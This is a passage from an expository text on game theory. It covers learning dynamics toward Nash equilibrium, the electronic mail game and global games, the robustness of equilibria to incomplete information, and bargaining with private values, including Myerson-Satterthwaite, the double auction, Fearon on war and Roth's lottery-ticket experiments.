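Dekel and Gul describe a result that players choose rationalizable actions exactly when they behave as if they were in a Nash equilibrium of a larger game. In that game, each player first sees a private signal, and players may have different priors about the signals. If they share a prior, they are in what Aumann called a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player does best to follow its signal if the others follow theirs. Drivers who obey a traffic light are an example.

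### Learning to predict an opponent

Players who meet repeatedly might learn each other's actions instead of deducing them. Suppose firm 2's cost is 0 but private, and the firms start by producing 3 and 4.5. Each period, each firm chooses its best response to the other's previous output. Firm 1 produces 2.25 in the next two periods and about 2.06 in the one after, while firm 2's output rises from 4.5 to about 4.88. Their outputs approach 2 and 5 without firm 1 learning firm 2's cost.

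These firms are not very sophisticated, since each assumes that the other will never change its output. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about the strategies their opponents might use throughout an infinitely repeated game. They update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoffs. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies they choose, the players learn to predict each other accurately and eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

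Beliefs are compatible in this sense if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, however small. Suppose Colin always shows heads. Rowena thinks there is a 1% chance of this and a 99% chance that he tosses a fair coin each day. Each day of heads doubles the odds she gives to his always showing heads. She gives it a probability of about 56% after 7 days and over 99% after 14. If she had started with a probability of zero, no number of heads would have persuaded her.

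The difficulty is that players are trying to learn about opponents who are also learning. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives an example based on the work of John Nachbar. Two players each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After almost any history, one action looks slightly better to a player than the other, so the player chooses it for certain, and which action looks better depends on the history. Neither player is using a fixed probability, so neither belief contains a grain of truth. Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies the beliefs would lead players to choose.

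Foster and Young then show that the problem doesn't depend on the type of belief. In their version of the game, B buys A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if only A's coin shows heads and a bag of chips if only B's does. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose first that the players care only about the current day. If A is sure to show tails and B predicts this, B will show heads. But if A predicts that, A will show heads too. No pair of definite actions lets both players predict correctly, so at least one of them must randomise. A player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, B's payoffs are equal only if B's tastes for the treats satisfy one particular equation. The players' initial beliefs and past actions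 allow only a finite number of such predictions on any day. If tastes can take any value in a range, the chance that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who care about the future. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability, and add to each payoff a small random amount known only to the player who receives it. For almost all the resulting payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not settle close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever the players believe and however they learn from past actions.

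If everyone knew the payoffs, the players could calculate the equilibrium. But A's equilibrium probability of showing heads is the one that makes B indifferent, so it depends on B's payoffs, which A doesn't know. The theorem doesn't affect the duopoly, which has an equilibrium where each firm chooses a definite output. The theorem also concerns what the players can predict, and an outside observer may see more orderly behavior. Foster and Young note that if each player responds to the other's past frequency of heads, those frequencies can approach the equilibrium even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

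### Adjusting without knowing the other's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies players who adjust their strategies by a rule and need not be rational. A rule is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule converges stably to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

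One of their proofs uses a game with three players, who each choose X or Y. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i gets a_i for playing X against Y, 1 for playing Y against X, and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays X with probability

a_3/(a_3 + 1)

because this makes player 3 indifferent. If all three parameters are 1, everyone plays X with probability 0.5. If a_3 is 1.5 instead, player 1's equilibrium probability is 0.6 and the others' are still 0.5. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) calls a_3 a hidden parameter, since player 1 doesn't know it.

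Suppose the players' probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. If a_3 is 1.5, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 must stay at 0.6. But player 1's rule cannot depend on a_3, so player 1 must also stay there if a_3 is 1, even though its equilibrium probability is then 0.5. The same argument applies to any probability close to 0.5, and to each of the other players. Close to the equilibrium, a player's own deviation therefore gives it no tendency to return. The matrix that describes small movements has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Deviations reliably die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero.

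Hart and Mas-Colell point out that these players know their own payoffs and everyone's strategies, which is exactly what Aumann and Brandenburger's observation requires. That knowledge is enough for rational players to be in equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that they will reach one.

The result does not hold for some kinds of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs reveal the other's, and some uncoupled rules do converge. Other uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria in general, and some stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

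### Memory, chance and time

The result also depends on assuming that players can't randomise or remember past play. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, describe a simple rule that uses both. If every player has repeated their own action for the last two periods, a player whose action is a best response plays it again. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. No player can recognise an equilibrium alone, but any player who isn't best-responding will eventually change action, which makes everyone choose at random again. In any game with a pure equilibrium, where no player randomises, play eventually reaches one and stays there. Remembering only one period isn't enough in general. With a longer memory, similar rules can bring the long-run frequencies of play close to a mixed equilibrium.

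Players who don't know each other's payoffs can find an equilibrium, but in games with many players the search may take too long to be useful. According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), there are games with two actions per player in which any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium.

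Memory can help players reach an equilibrium without random search. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025) studies players who keep track of extra quantities, such as forecasts of their payoffs. For almost any game with an equilibrium in which everyone mixes over all their actions, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby. But no single rule works for every game. The paper constructs pairs of games in which any rule that converges to the mixed equilibrium of one fails to converge to that of the other. Choosing the right rule therefore seems to require some knowledge of the game, including the others' payoffs, even if following the rule does not.

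So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which mixed equilibria uncoupled learners can reach when they move gradually towards a slightly randomised best response. The equilibria they reach robustly are those where no joint change of strategy would make everyone better off, ignoring the parts of each player's payoff that its own action doesn't affect. Players who fail to converge may therefore lose nothing, since they might have done worse at the equilibrium.

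Some learners know even less, because they see only their own past actions and payoffs. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) reports that no rule based on this information alone makes play settle permanently on a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, in every game that has one. In most such games, however, a rule called trial-and-error learning can keep players at a pure equilibrium as close to 100% of the time as desired. Toonsi and Shamma also extend their results on mixed equilibria to players who see only the payoffs they receive.

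If the players in Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game knew everyone's payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and move straight towards it. But *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents games in which no dynamics, uncoupled or not, guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, so knowing everyone's payoffs is not enough in every game.

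## Costs that are almost common knowledge

Real costs are never strictly common knowledge, so people who assume complete information hope that players who nearly know each other's payoffs will behave almost as if they fully knew them. This holds in the Cournot duopoly. If firm 1 is 99% sure that firm 2's cost is low, and firm 2 knows this, firm 1 produces 2.02 instead of the 2 it would produce if it were certain. Doubts at higher orders matter less, because each firm changes its output by only half of any change it expects in the other's, so the effect of a doubt halves with each further order of belief.

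Small doubts can matter much more when players need to coordinate. Suppose two players can each invest in a project at a cost of 1 − θ. The project pays each of them 1 if both invest, and nothing if only one does. Their net payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 invests | Player 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Player 1 stays out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

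A player who knows θ should invest if the chance that the other player will invest is at least the cost, 1 − θ. Investing is therefore dominant if θ is above 1, and staying out is dominant if θ is below 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out.

### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein published the *electronic mail game* in 1989. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, by Weinstein and Yildiz, gives a version with the payoffs above. The version here uses smaller probabilities of trouble than theirs.

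Let θ be 0.4 with probability 0.99 and −0.4 with probability 0.01. Only player 1 learns its value. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then decides whether to invest.

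When θ is 0.4, the computers send 100 messages on average, and more than a third of the time the first 100 all arrive. Both players then know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred levels. If θ were common knowledge, they could both invest and earn 0.4 each. In this game neither ever invests, for the following reasons:

1. If θ is −0.4, player 1 stays out, because staying out is dominant.
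2. Suppose player 2 has received no message. Either θ is −0.4, which has a probability of 0.01, or θ is 0.4 and the first message got lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that θ is −0.4 is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.5025. Investing would lose 1.4 in that case and gain at most 0.4 in the other, so player 2 stays out.
3. Suppose player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost or the confirmation did. The chance that it was the message is again about 0.5025, and player 2 then stays out, by step 2. Player 2 therefore invests with a probability of at most 0.4975. Investing costs 0.6, so player 1 stays out.
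4. A player 2 who has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more is in a similar position, since player 1 has probably not received it and stays out by step 3. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

More reliable computers wouldn't help. When a message goes unanswered, the message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because the other computer replies only if the message arrives.

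This game is unrealistic in that its messages are automatic and the exchange could go on forever. *Faulty Communication* studies variations on the game and finds that the conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and in some cases with more than two players, and that it may hold if players choose whether to communicate.

### Many levels of knowledge or common belief

The players would do better without the confirmations. Suppose player 1's computer sends one message when θ is 0.4, and player 2's computer doesn't reply. Then there is an equilibrium in which player 1 invests whenever θ is 0.4 and player 2 invests whenever the message arrives. Player 1 thinks player 2 will invest with probability 0.99, which is well above the cost of 0.6. When the message arrives, player 2 knows that player 1 will invest.

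Player 1 can't be certain in this version that player 2 knows θ, so the players have fewer levels of knowledge than they would after even one confirmation. But when the single message arrives, they have common 0.99-belief that θ is 0.4, which is more useful. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the electronic mail game, each player thinks the other is probably one step behind, so it is never common p-belief that θ is 0.4 for any p of 0.5 or more.

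*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) reviews the result that explains the difference. Suppose each player's equilibrium action is a best response whenever that player assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing theirs. Then a game with uncertain payoffs has an equilibrium in which players take these actions whenever the original payoffs are common p-belief. Investing at θ = 0.4 requires a p of 0.6, and the payoffs are common 0.6-belief after one unconfirmed message but not after a hundred confirmations.

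### A global game

In a *global game*, every player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme first studied such games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and Morris and Shin work through an example of theirs with the same payoffs as above. Each player sees a signal equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. All values of θ are equally likely beforehand, so a player with signal x expects θ to be x on average and believes that the other player's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ√2.

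A player with a signal below 0 stays out, because it expects to lose by investing even if the other invests. A player with a signal just above 0 can work this out. It thinks there is almost a 1/2 chance that the other's signal is below 0, so it stays out too. In general, if the other player stays out at all signals below k, a player with signal x expects at most

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ))

from investing, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The second term is the probability that the other's signal is below k.

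Suppose σ is 0.1. With k = 0, the expression is negative for all signals below about 0.15, so nobody with such a signal invests. Using 0.15 as the new k raises the limit to about 0.25, and later rounds raise it to 0.31, 0.36 and eventually 1/2. By the same reasoning from the other end, players with signals above 1 invest, so players above 0.85 do too, then those above 0.75, and so on down to 1/2. The only rule that survives is to invest if the signal is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below.

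The limit is 1/2 because a player at the threshold believes the other invests with probability 1/2. Both players' errors have the same distribution, and nothing known beforehand suggests that θ is higher or lower than the player's signal, so the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. A player at the threshold must also be indifferent, so the cost it expects to pay must be 1/2. Making σ smaller brings the two signals closer together, but a player still doesn't know which is higher.

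Suppose σ is only 0.006 and both players see a signal of 0.4. Each is then at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are at least 99% sure of this, and so on for ten levels. Yet neither invests. Each further level requires a signal about 0.02 higher, so a signal of 0.4 supports only a limited number of levels. Morris and Shin show that if p is more than 1/2, it is never common p-belief that θ is above any given number.

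The calculation is the same if each player knows its own cost exactly but knows only that the other's cost is close to its own, with the same normal errors. When there are many players and each gains from the others' investing, a player at the threshold thinks the share who invest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Morris and Shin point out that this gives a simple rule of thumb to a player who knows nothing about the others, who can assume every share is equally likely and choose the best response without going through the rounds of elimination.

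Carlsson and van Damme prove that in any game with two players and two actions each, as the errors vanish, players follow *risk dominance*, a criterion Harsanyi and Selten proposed. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best response when the other player is equally likely to take either action.

### Other small doubts, other outcomes

A modeller could choose between equilibria by treating complete information as the limit of a global game, and would then predict investment only when θ is above 1/2. But other kinds of small doubt lead to other predictions.

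In a variation that Weinstein and Yildiz take from Morris and Shin, everyone knows beforehand that θ is normally distributed around some number y. As the private signals become more precise, this distribution narrows too, but more slowly. The private signals become far more informative than y, and a player's beliefs at any given order approach those it would have under common knowledge of θ. But the threshold t approaches the solution of

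t = Φ(√π(t − y))

Players invest at signals above about 0.05 if the public forecast y is 1, but only above about 0.95 if y is 0. At θ = 0.4, both players therefore invest if y is 1 and stay out if y is 0. The forecast has such a large effect because it helps each player guess whether the other's signal is higher or lower than its own.

The electronic mail game can also lead to investment. In another example from Weinstein and Yildiz, θ is 0.4 or 1.2 with equal probability, and the computers send messages only if it is 0.4. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost. If θ is 1.2, investing is dominant for player 1. A player 2 who receives no message thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is 1.2, so it invests too. After that, each player thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its own last message was lost, in which case the other player is one step earlier in this argument and invests. Since 2/3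 is more than the cost of 0.6, everyone invests, however many messages arrive.

Weinstein and Yildiz's *structure theorem*, published in 2007, generalises these examples. If an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then for any number k there is another type whose first k orders of belief are almost the same, but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if this second type's beliefs change slightly. Weinstein and Yildiz prove this by starting with types that have a dominant action, then constructing types who expect to face these types, types who expect to face those, and so on, until the only large differences from the original beliefs are at orders above k.

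The theorem needs a *richness condition*, which is that every action must be strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. In the investment game, θ must be able to go above 1 as well as below 0. If it were common knowledge that θ was below 1, staying out would always be a best response to the other player staying out, so no doubts about payoffs could make investing the only rationalizable action.

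Economists often choose between equilibria by applying a *refinement*, such as a rule that players pick the equilibrium best for all of them. At θ = 0.4, this rule predicts that both will invest. But a researcher who has checked the players' beliefs up to the kth order can't rule out that they are nearby types for whom staying out is the only rationalizable action. The refinement would have to predict staying out for those types. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's prediction is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the refinement wasn't needed. This is true even if the researcher considers only models with a common prior. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show a similar result for repeated games, even when the nearby types believe that the repeated-game payoff structure is common knowledge.

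Penta (2013) objects that the richness condition essentially relaxes every common knowledge assumption about payoffs, and that this test is often more demanding than necessary. The objection seems right for many applications. A modeller may not know a firm's exact cost but can be confident that nobody expects the firm to pay customers to take its product. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, question a different assumption, that players are sure the others can reason to unlimited depth. If players may slightly doubt this, several outcomes can remain possible under small changes in belief.

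### Equilibria that survive small doubts

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) reach a less negative conclusion by measuring small doubts differently. They consider all games in which there is a high prior probability that the payoffs are those of the original game and each player knows its own payoffs. An equilibrium is *robust* if every such game has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour.

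At θ = 0.4, investing fails this test, as the electronic mail game with 1% probabilities shows. Staying out passes. It is a best response if the other player stays out with a probability of at least 0.4, and Kajii and Morris prove that a likely event is usually common p-belief when p is this low. With two players, if the payoffs are as expected and each player knows its own with probability 1 − δ, this is common p-belief with a probability of at least

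1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)

for any p below 1/2. If δ is 0.01 and p is 0.4, this is 0.97, so there is an equilibrium in which both players stay out at least 97% of the time. Investing needs a p of 0.6, for which there is no such guarantee. When θ is above 1/2, investing is robust and staying out isn't.

Weinstein and Yildiz's example in which everyone invests at θ = 0.4 doesn't contradict this. It gives θ = 0.4 a prior probability of only 1/2, so the doubt about θ isn't small by Kajii and Morris's measure.

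Some games have no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe action that pays 1/4. Player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 3 from player 2, and player 2 from player 1. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for differing, −1 for matching and 0 if the player it wants to differ from plays safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. Now suppose there is a tiny chance that heads is dominant for player 3. If player 1's information makes it at least 2/3 sure of this, it chooses tails. Player 2 may then be at least 2/3 sure that player 1 is choosing tails, so it chooses heads, and so on around the circle. Kajii and Morris construct the players' information so that this chain reaches every type, and nobody ever plays safe.

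They also prove that an equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. This result covers games in which repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves each player with one action. It is a good reason to trust the complete-information model in games like the duopoly, although the proof is for games with finitely many actions.

The two measures suit different situations. Kajii and Morris's measure makes sense if there really was an earlier stage, or if the modeller knows how often players like these have unusual payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz argue that in many situations there was no such stage, much as Gul argued about common priors. They add that a researcher can observe only the players' present beliefs, up to some finite order, but concede that a researcher with even a rough prior over models can do better. In their electronic mail games, fewer than one exchange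 in a thousand reaches ten messages. A researcher who initially thought common knowledge was reasonably likely, and then found ten levels of knowledge, should conclude that the players probably had common knowledge.

### Experiments with public and private information

These theories predict that telling everyone the payoffs publicly will have a very different effect from giving each person a slightly inaccurate private signal. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this prediction with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They based the experiment on models of currency crises, in which traders profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell too.

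The students played in groups of 15. In each of 16 rounds, they made ten choices between a safe action, which paid 20 or 50 depending on the stage of the session, and a risky one. The risky action paid Y if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and higher values required fewer students. In the 13 sessions with public information, everyone saw Y, while in the 12 with private information, each student saw a different number within 10 of it.

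In most sessions, the risky action succeeded if at least (80 − Y)/4 students chose it. When the safe action paid 20 and Y was public, everyone taking the risk and everyone choosing the safe action were both equilibria for Y between 20 and 76. At 76, one student was enough for the risky action to succeed. The best equilibrium for the students was to take the risk whenever Y was above 20. A student who thought that every number of others taking the risk was equally likely would have taken it only when Y was at least 44.

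In both kinds of session, students chose the risky action when the number they saw was above some threshold. With public information, the thresholds lay between those of the best equilibrium and the global game. Students with public information settled on a threshold quickly, succeeded more often and earned more than those with private information. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), reports that thresholds were closer to the global game's prediction with private information, but that behaviour differed little. Thresholds were about equally predictable under both conditions, although public information allows many equilibria in theory. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, thresholds moved as the global game predicts.

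Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference between public and private information in an experiment that Heinemann and colleagues describe. Subjects in both conditions converged to the equilibrium of the private-information game. That equilibrium was also the maximin choice, so subjects may have chosen it out of caution.

When modelling human players, treating nearly known payoffs as known is therefore probably safer than the electronic mail game suggests. It is less clear which equilibrium to expect. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino found that as private signals became very precise, subjects came close to the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one. More precise signals also moved thresholds in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts. They suggest that sentiments, which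 affect how people perceive their uncertainty about others' actions, could explain both results.

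## Bargaining with private values, in theory and in experiments

Like the investors in the last section, bargainers have to coordinate, but each prefers different terms. Suppose a machine is worth 0.6 to a buyer and 0.4 to its seller. Both gain from a sale at any price in between. If each knows the other's value, they only have to settle on a price. If the values are private, the buyer has a reason to act as if the machine were worth less to her, and the seller as if it were worth more to him, so they may not trade at all.

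### Why some good trades must fail

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rules can fully prevent such failures. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The buyer's value, v, and the seller's cost, c, are private and independent. Each can lie anywhere in some interval, and both sides know the probabilities.
- The two intervals overlap, so it isn't obvious beforehand whether the two should trade.
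- Both sides care only about their own expected profit.
- Each side can refuse to take part after learning its own value or cost.
- No outsider adds money to the deal.

Under these conditions, no rules have a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the two sides trade whenever v is above c and never when it is below.

The proof is easiest to follow when v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the two sides traded whenever v was above c, the total gain would average 1/6. Suppose some rules achieve this.

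1. A buyer with value v then trades whenever the seller's cost is below v, which has probability v.
2. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount e could behave exactly as if her value were v. She would trade just as often and pay just as much, but each trade would be worth e more to her. Her expected profit must therefore be higher by at least e × v, or she would do this. By the same argument in the other direction, it can't be higher by much more than that.
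3. A buyer with a value of 0 must expect at least 0, since she could refuse to take part. Adding up the increases from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v an expected profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
4. By symmetry, sellers must also expect at least 1/6 on average. Together the two sides need 1/3, but their trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

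Efficient trade gives high-value buyers a reason to pretend their values are low. The rules have to leave these buyers the profit in step 3 so that they gain nothing by pretending.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the two sides should trade. If values lie between 2 and 3 and costs between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1.5 suits every buyer and seller. The theorem also requires private information on both sides. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is 0.4, and the buyer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she offers 0.4 whenever her value is higher, and every worthwhile trade happens. But worthwhile trades can fail if the uninformed side makes the offer. A seller with a known cost of 0 who doesn't know the buyer's value would demand 0.5, and half of all buyers would refuse.

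### The double auction

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, studied a simple set of rules for this kind of bargaining. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. With values and costs between 0 and 1 as before, there is an equilibrium in which

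bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

asking price = (2/3)c + 1/4

Asking prices are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If a buyer raises her bid, b, by a tiny amount, she gains some extra trades, each worth v − b to her. But she also pays half of the increase on every trade she would have made anyway, where the asking price is between 1/4 and b. These effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, and solving for b gives the formula for her bid. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

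The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. The buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48 and the seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade. The average total gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The two sides miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the smallest gains.

*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* attributes the appeal of this equilibrium partly to its simplicity, since each side's strategy is a straight line. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules could yield a higher average gain in this example.

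To bid this way, each side needs to know how likely the other's possible values are. A fixed price of 0.5, which each side may accept or refuse, requires no such knowledge. The two sides then trade when v is above 0.5 and c is below it, which yields an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of what is possible. In this example, knowing the right probabilities adds only another 9% of the possible gain.

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer from either side also yields 1/8 in theory, so the double auction should do better. But *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures*, which reviews experiments with private information, reports that when there was only one round, simultaneous offers did worse than letting either the buyer or the seller go first. One possible reason is that the double auction has many equilibria and real bargainers may not all expect the same one, whereas a buyer who faces a firm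 offer doesn't have to guess what the seller will do.

### Bargaining to avoid a war

The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to find one.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost it 0.1, so it expects 0.5 from war. If fighting would also cost state B 0.1, B expects 0.3, and both would prefer any division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

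Now suppose that B's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.3, that only B knows which, and that A makes one demand. Both types of B would accept a demand of 0.7, but only the high-cost type would accept 0.9. If A thinks there is a 3/4 chance that B's cost is high, it expects 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 from demanding 0.9. This is more than the 0.7 it could get for certain, so A demands 0.9, and the two states fight whenever B's cost is low.

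Low-cost B would like to tell A that it is willing to fight, since the two of them could then avoid a war. But high-cost B would claim the same thing, because if it were believed, A would leave it 0.3 of the territory instead of 0.1. Fearon argued that private information can explain a war only if states also have an incentive to misrepresent it, because states with nothing to gain from lying could tell each other what they know.

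A state that could prove its cost would often want to, as the low-cost firm did in the Cournot market. But if a state is confident because of a secret weapon or plan of attack, revealing it lets the enemy prepare, which can reduce the advantage the state wanted to prove. The state might still reveal the secret if the enemy could make a binding promise not to exploit it. Fearon treats the inability to make binding promises as a separate cause of war, which can operate even when neither side has secrets.

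### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In these models, bargaining fails because each side's objective is private. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran experiments in which the objectives were, according to standard theory, common knowledge. They varied whether the players knew something else about each other, which in theory should have made no difference.

The theory they tested came from a 1950 paper by Nash. When two players have to agree on how to divide something, Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their utility gains over having no agreement. The solution is hard to test because utility is hard to observe. An early experiment by Nydegger and Owen, described in Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), treated money as utility. Pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one student and two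 cents each to the other. Nash's solution gives each student 30 chips. All ten pairs instead chose 40 and 20, so that each student received 40 cents.

A defender of the theory could reply that the students' utility might not be proportional to money. Roth and Malouf removed this objection in 1979 by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players could have different prizes. If they didn't agree before a deadline, neither won anything.

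A player in this game ends up with either the prize or nothing. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so one can set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of the prize at 1, whatever the prize is and however the player feels about risk. The expected utility of 40 tickets is then 0.4. Each player wants as many tickets as possible, and both know this even if neither knows the other's prize. If one player gets a fraction p of the tickets, Nash's product is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that a broad class of theories predicts this equal split regardless of the prizes and of who knows them.

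In one of the games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When each player knew only their own prize, the shares differed by an average of 2.5 tickets. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize averaged 34.6 tickets more than the other, a split of about 67 to 33. A split of 75 to 25 would have given them equal expected winnings. The samples were small, with 8 pairs in the first condition and 11 in the second. But the difference was large, and later experiments reproduced it.

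Roth at first suspected that the players who knew both prizes behaved differently because they could use more arguments. He, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested this by stating the prizes in chips, which each player could later exchange for money at a private rate. Roth and Schoumaker describe the results in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982). Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what they were worth, could make every argument about chips that the earlier players had made about money. They still split the tickets about equally. When players knew the prizes in money, the split again shifted towards the player with the smaller prize.

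The rules of the game don't make money a better basis for an argument than chips. In a passage Crawford quotes in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought that no one could predict such shared understandings by deduction alone, any more than one could prove that a joke is bound to be funny.

### Who knows both prizes

In these experiments, either both players knew the other's prize or neither did. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) separated the effects of each player's knowledge. One player had a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5, and each knew their own. The experiment varied who also knew the other player's prize: neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both.

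Roth and Murnighan ran each of these four conditions in two ways. In half of the pairs, both players read the same instructions explaining who would know what, which made the information condition common knowledge. In the other half, the instructions explained only that each player's private information might or might not include the other's prize. For example, a $5 player might read that the other "may or may not know" the value of the $5 prize.

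The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. They clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player did not know both. When the $5 player did, there was also a second cluster, with 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the $20 player, which gives each expected winnings of $4. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports that agreements shifted more than halfway towards equal expected winnings when the $5 player knew both prizes, so the $5 player averaged more than 65 tickets.

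Some pairs never agreed. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage in each condition:

| Who knew both prizes | With common knowledge of who knew | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Pairs failed to agree most often, 33% of the time, when only the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know that the $20 player lacked this information. A $20 player who heard that the other's prize was only $5 had good reason to be sceptical, but as Roth points out, the $5 player couldn't tell whether this scepticism was honest or a ploy. When both players knew who had the information, only 19% of pairs failed to agree, although each player knew no more about the prizes than before.

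Roth and Schoumaker summarise the experiment as showing more disagreement without common knowledge, but the table shows this only for pairs in which the $5 player knew both prizes. In the other two rows, disagreement was slightly less common without common knowledge, though these differences may be due to chance. According to Roth, the 33% and 26% figures were significantly higher than the rest.

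Without common knowledge, the $5 players gained nothing on average from knowing both prizes. They got more tickets per agreement but reached fewer agreements, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A player who splits the tickets equally and fails to agree 8% of the time averages 46 tickets. A player who fails to agree 33% of the time needs about 69 tickets per agreement to do as well. Roth concludes that neither player could have gained by behaving as players did in another of these conditions, as one would expect in equilibrium.

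The $20 players had an incentive to hide their prize, and they seem to have understood this. Players could exchange messages. Crawford reports that when it was common knowledge that only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the $20. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most of them settled for 50–50.

### Competing norms and expectations

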